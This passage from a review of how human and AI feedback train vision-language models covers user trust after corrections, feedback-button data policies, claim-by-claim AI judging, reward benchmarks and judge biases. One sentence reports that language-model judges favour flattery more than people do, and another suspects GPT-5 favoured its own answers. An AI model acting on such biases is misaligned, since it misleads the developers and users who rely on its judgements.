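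The difference in measures may explain some of the disagreement between the results. Someone may think poorly of a face detector and still use it, because fixing its boxes is quicker than drawing them all. But the difference can't explain all of it, since the third forecasting study also asked people what they thought of the model. Those who had been able to adjust it were more confident in it, relative to their confidence in themselves, than those who hadn't. They were also more likely to use it without any adjustment in the next round (30% compared with 12%). Part of that gap may exist because the people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't found out how badly they would do.

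Honeycutt and colleagues favour the further explanation that people mind correcting plain mistakes but don't mind teaching a system their own judgement. They tested this on text, with 144 crowdworkers and then 94 students. A program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could choose different words, which is partly a matter of opinion. These participants trusted the program about as much as those who only corrected the subject or gave no feedback.

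If this is right, people should lose more trust in a multimodal model when they correct a false caption than when they pick the best of four pictures. The idea is plausible, but the text program also explained its decisions and the face detector didn't, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could give all participants the same vision-language model and the same set of captions, a fifth of them false. Half the participants would correct the false captions themselves, while the other half would see the same errors already marked and corrected. Everyone would then caption new photographs for a bonus, choosing whether to use the model's captions or write their own. Within each half, some people would be allowed to edit any model captions they used, and others would have to leave them unchanged.

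If correcting errors makes people remember them, those who made corrections should report lower trust whether or not they can edit later. If control matters, those who can edit should choose the model more often, whether or not they made corrections earlier. If the earlier results differ because the studies measured different things, the same people should report less trust but use the model more. About 160 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a trust gap as large as the one found in 2020. Testing whether the effect of correcting errors depends on being able to edit would take several times as many.

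The researcher should also vary the model's accuracy. Otherwise the experiment could show that trust had fallen, but not whether it had fallen too far.

### Does visible improvement restore trust?

The 2020 experiment tested this directly. For some participants the face detector improved from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, for others it stayed at 80%, and for the rest it fell from 90% to 70%. Participants noticed, and the direction of change explained about 40% of the variation in how they thought the system had changed. Those who made corrections and saw the system improve were more inclined to agree that it had used their input correctly than those who saw no change. But trust did not differ significantly between the three versions.

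This surprised Honeycutt and colleagues because, in earlier research on human teams, people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input and less when the leader ignored it. But a session of about 14 minutes with a simulated detector may be too short for trust to recover, and every version made the same total number of errors.

In both text experiments, participants thought the program was more accurate in the last round than in the first, although it was right 80% of the time throughout. Participants who gave no feedback thought so too, so the belief that the program was learning from them can't be the main cause. Participants may have got used to the program's reasoning. A user's impression that a model has improved is therefore poor evidence that their feedback worked.

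Chiatti and colleagues ran a small workshop on how trust develops with an actual vision-language model. Eight students and staff at a university in Berlin worked in pairs on questions about short videos. They compared a blindfolded partner's answers with those of GPT-4o, which received only a written description, and Video-LLaMA, which received the video. Neither model improved in response to feedback, so the workshop can't show whether improvement restores trust. Chiatti and colleagues say that how users' trust in these models builds and changes is an open problem, and that studies of it rarely involve users directly.

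### Do people stop checking?

A user who believes a model has learned from a correction might check its next answer less carefully. Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments can't test this, because participants had to check every result. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that none of the research it reviews directly tests whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use.

Indirect evidence, mostly from text tools, suggests the risk is real. *Semantic Commit* (2025) describes a system that helps people update what an AI remembers about their wishes. Eight participants said they wouldn't trust the AI to make unchecked changes, but participants still occasionally relied on it too much. If the system failed to flag a conflict between old and new instructions, they could assume there was none. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on a literature review tool that made users confirm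 its work at set points. Even so, 22 of 63 users reported high trust in summaries they hadn't checked.

Correcting an AI's reading of an image can create something new to check. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (2026) deals with food records that an AI makes from photographs. If a user says that the rice is cauliflower, the system may also have to change the portion size, weight and nutrients. The user sees the corrected name but may not notice that the weight is wrong.

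Learning the right answers helps people judge when to rely on a model. In the text-only experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted how much they relied on the model to match its accuracy when the researchers told them the right answer after each round. Without that information, they didn't adjust significantly. Even people who learned that the model had been wrong four times in a row kept relying on it more than chance would explain, unless they had been very confident in their own answer. People who can see a photograph can often work out the right answer themselves, but a blind user asking what the photograph shows usually can't, nor can a patient asking about an X-ray.

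### What users are told about their feedback

Rating a reply can share more than users expect. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that people can opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used for training. But if they then give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. In the Playground, OpenAI's testing page for developers, OpenAI lists uploaded files among the things that a thumbs-down report can share, which could include a photograph the user asked about.

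Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for its business products. By default, Anthropic doesn't train on these customers' conversations, but when someone presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic unlinks the feedback from the user's identity before using it and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations.

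These pages are fairly clear, but users have to look for them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. Most gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback, including whether it would change the model for everyone or only that user's results. Some showed an explanation only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, when the vote might already have been sent. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 people about ChatGPT, the most common reason for not giving feedback was not knowing that the option existed.

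A well-designed form can also increase users' trust before the company acts on any feedback. Frik and colleagues had 13 eBay users try a mock-up of a new feedback form. eBay funded the research and employs two of the researchers. Some users doubted that anyone would read their comments, but after trying the form, participants said its focus on AI problems made them more confident that the company would use what they wrote. The researchers also advise companies to tell users how they will benefit, for example through better recommendations, which is good advice only if the users who give feedback do get those benefits.

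The thumb button is especially easy to misunderstand in the middle of a conversation. Suppose a model says that a woman is riding a motorcycle that is actually parked. The user presses thumbs-down, and a message thanks them. If the button only sends a report to the developer, the false statement stays in the conversation and nothing there contradicts it. When the user next asks what the rider is wearing, the model may well describe a jacket. A user who thinks the thumbs-down corrected the model may believe that description.

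The model can use a typed correction in its next answer, but OpenAI won't train on a ChatGPT exchange if the user has opted out. A short label beside the feedback button could explain how it differs from a reply: "This reports the answer to us. To correct it here, send a reply."

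## Can AI judges replace human raters?

Judging long answers to a million image questions would take more than 130,000 hours at the pace of MM-RLHF's raters, so many developers use AI judges instead.

To have an AI judge rate whole answers, the developer gives a vision-language model the picture, the question and two answers, and asks which answer is better. Like a hurried rater, the judge may prefer the longer of the two motorcycle captions for its detail, even though it has one false detail, the helmet on the seat, among five true ones. The developer can instead split each caption into claims and ask the judge about them one at a time, because "Is there a helmet on the seat?" is an easier question than "Which caption is better?"

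### Checking one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, built a training method around this idea. Several of them had earlier collected the human corrections for RLHF-V. The new method works as follows:

1. The model in training answers the same question several times, with the same settings but different random seeds, so the answers are alike in style.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
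3. The system turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. An open vision-language model, acting as judge, looks at the picture and answers. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as false.
5. The answer with fewer false claims wins the comparison.

The model trains on the resulting pairs with DPO and writes new answers, and the process repeats. The questions came from seven public datasets, which include everyday photographs, films, landmarks and pictures containing text.

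The score is minus the number of false claims. The short motorcycle caption gets 0 and the long one gets −1, with no credit for its five true details. To keep the model from learning to write less, the researchers dropped pairs with very short winners until winners and losers differed in length by less than one word on average.

People agreed with 96.7% of the judge's pairs when it checked answers claim by claim, but with only 66.7% when it rated whole answers. Before training, 54.5% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained a false object. Training on the whole-answer pairs lowered that only to 53.1%, while training on the claim-by-claim pairs lowered it to 20.6%. Pairs from a smaller judge that agreed with people 90% of the time lowered it to 33.0%, so the last few points of agreement seem to matter. These agreement rates cover only pairs in which the judge counted more errors in one answer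 than in the other.

The table shows the results of the full method next to those of models trained on human feedback.

| Model | Source of feedback | Descriptions with a false object | Answers with any false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 54.5% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B with RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | None | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| OmniLMM 12B with RLAIF-V | OmniLMM 12B | 4.5% | 35.6% |
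| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | People | 38.1% | 72.6% |
| RLHF-V 13B | People | 12.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4V | Undisclosed | 13.6% | 45.9% |

LLaVA-1.5 became more truthful than the model that judged it, which mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in 12.6% of its own descriptions. OmniLMM improved by judging its own outputs. Both results make sense if checking a single claim is easier than writing a true description.

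The table doesn't show that AI feedback is better than human feedback, because the models had different starting points. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on RLHF-V's human corrections. The resulting model described a false object in 28.5% of its descriptions, compared with 10.1% when trained on their own AI feedback. But the human raters had corrected another model's answers. When the researchers no longer required both answers in a pair to come from the same model under the same conditions, their own figure rose to 25.7%, so most of the advantage probably came from the choice of answers rather than the judge. A fairer test would have people rate LLaVA-1.5's own answers.

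The trained models also remained less useful than GPT-4V. In an automatic comparison with GPT-4V's answers, OmniLMM won 58.1% of the time on truthfulness but only 28.3% overall. A judge that only counts errors does not reward a model for giving more informative answers.

### How well judges match people on answers

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test of 5,211 pairs of answers to questions about pictures. It covers general questions, expert knowledge, mathematics, coding, safety and short visual questions. The judge sees both answers in random order and picks one, so guessing scores 50%.

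Experts, paid $250 an hour, labelled 2,421 of the pairs, and three people judged each example. In pilot rounds, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Some raters had objected to details they couldn't verify from the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers instructed raters to look for major errors and omissions, agreement rose to 75%. The researchers then dropped comparisons without a clear majority, so they tested the AI judges only on pairs where most raters agreed.

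Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 72.0%, and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. These totals partly measure whether a judge can solve the problem itself, because the right choice in 2,790 of the pairs came from existing answer keys. In the other 654, the preference pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so these pairs test agreement with people more directly. No judge got more than 69.0% of them right.

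Newer judges score higher on the whole test, though not all of them do. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent models, all of which now have successors. They also built two tests in which the judge has to pick the answer people liked best out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 64.6% | 78.2% | 82.4% |
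| Best of four answers about an image | 87.1% | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Best of four answers about a video | 50.1% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

Some of the rise in scores since 2025 may be artificial, because the public version of Multimodal RewardBench leaves out 500 pairs about hateful memes, which judges found especially hard, for licensing reasons. Without those pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original score would have been 73.2%, a small change compared with Gemini's ten-point gain.

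GPT-5 came last on the first test and first by a wide margin on the second. It had written some of the answers in the second test, so a bias toward its own style may have raised its score. The video scores are low for all three models, but people also found those answers hard to rank. Their 94,000 judgements contained many loops, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and removing them meant discarding about 22% of the links between answers.

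### Judging by a stated criterion

In the Omni-Reward test, the judge must apply the written criterion that comes with each comparison. In one example, the question is what techniques a painting uses to convey emotion. The first answer discusses brushstrokes and colour contrast, and the second compares the picture to a restless dream. The first answer is better if the criterion is technical accuracy, and the second is better if the text is for a public exhibition, so a judge that always applies the same standard will get one of the two comparisons wrong.

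Judges may also declare a tie, so guessing scores about 33%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 66.5%, but scores varied widely between media. GPT-4o scored 78.2% on text, 61.7% on answers about images, 59.3% on generated images and 44.5% on generated sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 31.9% on generated sound, no better than guessing.

Jin and colleagues trained their own reward model, which scored 65.4% overall and 64.0% on generated sound, up from 21.9% for the model they started from. Few if any of the training pairs involved sound, so some skill at judging seems to carry over between media. The overall score fell to 58.7% without the training pairs that included written criteria.

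More recent work offers little evidence on whether newer judges do better on this test. In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) used only the test's image portion, without ties, and reported the result as part of an average across seven tests.

### A high test score may not mean a useful judge

Developers often pick a judge by its score on such tests. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a good reason for caution in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They trained small reward models without human preference labels. A program took captions from the web and changed one fact in each, so that "two brown horses beside a red fence" might now have a blue fence, and the models learned to score the original higher. Making 22,000 such pairs took ten seconds on one processor core, while 22,000 human comparisons at thirty cents each would cost $6,600.

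The largest of these models beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench and roughly matched it on two other tests, including Multimodal RewardBench. But two versions trained on different halves of the edited captions differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations, even though their benchmark scores were similar. The researchers then retrained the reward model on the captioning model's own errors, which automatic checks had found. The retrained version scored worse on every reward benchmark, but using it to choose among candidate captions lowered a standard measure of invented objects by 5.1 points.

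Zou and colleagues found something similar when they compared their training method with two standard ones. At one model size, the standard methods produced models that were better at judging other models' answers but gave worse answers themselves. A developer should therefore test a judge on the outputs it will rate.

### The cat and the cockroach

AI judges of generated pictures can fail on choices that people find fairly easy. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) presents a test of such choices called ProtoBias. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond and allows only one small branch behind it. The first picture shows a cockroach and one branch, which matches the prompt because a cockroach is an animal. The second shows a cat but doesn't match, because the branch is wrong.

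The full test has 45,400 such pairs of pictures, showing animals, objects and people. In the pairs with people, the more typical picture follows a stereotype that links religion, nationality or sexual orientation to traits such as wealth or intellect. The wrong detail is always something visible, such as a number, a colour or a position. The right and wrong pictures scored almost equally on automatic measures of picture quality, so blur or distortion can't explain the results.

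Six raters, all researchers or graduates, judged 900 pairs. The table shows how often a majority of them and each automatic judge chose the picture that matched the prompt. VQAScore uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

| Judge | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 54% | 51% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 62% | 48% |
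| VQAScore | 51% | 55% | 47% |
| PickScore | 32% | 31% | 34% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% | 32% | 38% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 32% | 28% |

GPT-5's result may look worse than it is because Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures. Each judge scored the two pictures separately, and a judge that gave both 8 out of 10 missed the difference but didn't rate the wrong one higher. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 produce finely graded scores that rarely tie, so they rated the wrong picture higher about two-thirds of the time or more.

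PickScore's result is partly excusable because it predicts which picture people like, and most people would rather look at a cat than a cockroach. That makes it unsuitable for checking whether pictures match their prompts.

The reward models probably didn't learn this bias from human choices alone. CLIPScore, which uses no human preferences, did as badly as any of them, and both PickScore and HPSv2 started from CLIP. The more likely source is the pictures and captions CLIP was trained on, which people also made and which include far more cats than cockroaches. The preference for attractive faces seems to come from raters' votes, since it was weak in CLIP and strong in several reward models trained on those votes. AI judges can therefore pick up human habits from both CLIP's training data and raters' votes, and better instructions for raters would address only the votes. Large language models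 used as judges also have style biases, including a stronger preference for flattery than people showed.

Training can remove this particular fault. Roy and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 examples, and its accuracy rose to between 91% and 98%. It beat the human majority by 16 points on objects, which suggests it partly learned how the researchers had built the pairs.

### Where judges do best

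AI judges do best on narrow questions with a definite answer. On Multimodal RewardBench's short visual questions, which include counting objects, the three leading judges of 2025 scored 86% to 87%, far above their scores on general preferences. Judges count less reliably when they have to give a single score for the whole picture, as in the example of the branch by the pond.

Judges can also locate errors, but they locate some types better than others. In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark the false words in an answer, name the type of error and explain it. They compared it with general models on image captions from HalLoc, a separate test. The table shows how often each model both found an error and named its type correctly.

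| Type of error | GPT-5.5 | HalluScope-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 84% | 91% |
| Attribute, such as colour | 56% | 58% |
| Relationship between objects | 32% | 60% |

HalluScope-8B also classified errors much better when the task was to read text in a picture. It scored about 81 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, compared with an average of 52 to 60 across all tasks.

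Marking exactly which words are wrong in a long description is harder. On answers from RLHF-V's data, HalluScope-8B and the best general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Flash, each scored only about 43 out of 100. A judge with that score can show a human rater where to look first, but it isn't accurate enough to rewrite training data unchecked. Gemini-3-Pro produced the labels used to train HalluScope, so those labels will underrepresent errors that Gemini tends to miss.

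### Telling a model what it got wrong

Jin, Huang and colleagues then used these diagnoses as feedback. Over four rounds, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B comments on its previous answer and asked it to try again. The first column of results comes from their own test, and the second from AMBER, a separate test of image descriptions.

| Feedback to Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct answers | Descriptions with a hallucination |
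|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 54.2% |
| "Your answer may be wrong" (in substance) | 76.8% | 64.4% |
| False words marked | 77.6% | 53.1% |
| False words marked, with type of error | 79.4% | 54.2% |
| Full diagnosis with explanation | 81.2% | 52.9% |

The generic warning improved accuracy on the first test but made the descriptions worse. The model also named slightly more of the objects actually in the pictures, so it may have responded to vague criticism by writing more. A user who types "Are you sure?" about a description might get the same result.

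More detailed feedback helped more on the first test, but even the full diagnosis barely reduced Qwen's hallucinations on AMBER. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B improved much more. Its hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 33.3% to 20.5%, and its accuracy on the first test rose from 33.0% to 50.3%. These gains came from feedback on each answer, without changing the models' weights.

### Dividing the work

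People can decide which answer is better, and models can explain why. Zou and colleagues trained two copies of a vision-language model on 39,369 comparisons with human labels. One copy judged a pair, the other commented on the judgement, and the first could then revise it. The second copy wrote an improved answer only if both ended up agreeing with the human label. The method raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model on eight tests from 72.9 to 76.4, more than any of the six other training methods they tried. In one training run, however, the judging copy was less accurate after receiving the comments than before. The researchers don't report how much human work the method saves. Models are less dependable when they have to infer a person's reasons, as Llama 3 did when it expanded bare yes/no labels.

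People can also set the criteria and have a judge apply them, as in the Omni-Reward test. The checklists that Ban and colleagues added to Arena's votes are similar, except that a language model wrote the questions.

A third option is for people to audit the judge. To build ProtoBias, Roy and colleagues had two vision-language models check every generated picture against its detailed description. The models accepted about 90,800 pictures. One trained person then checked 900 of the models' decisions, half of them rejections, and disagreed with 14%. This saved a lot of labour, since the person looked at fewer than 1% of the pictures. But some bad pictures must have got through, which may be one reason the six raters didn't choose the "right" picture more often.

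Finally, people can label only the pairs on which AI judges disagree. None of these studies measured the saving, but a rough example illustrates it. Suppose two different judges rate 100,000 pairs and agree on 80,000. Paying people thirty cents each for the other 20,000 costs $6,000, compared with $30,000 for the full set. If the judges are right on 92% of the pairs they agree on and people are right on 95% of the rest, the final labels are 92.6% accurate. The developer would save 80% of the cost of human labeling and lose about two percentage points of accuracy compared with using people throughout.

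AI judges often make the same mistakes as one another. PickScore and HPSv2 would both tend to choose the cat, so a person would never see that pair. The developer should also send people a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree. Checking 400 of them would cost $120 and would measure the judges' accuracy to within about three percentage points.
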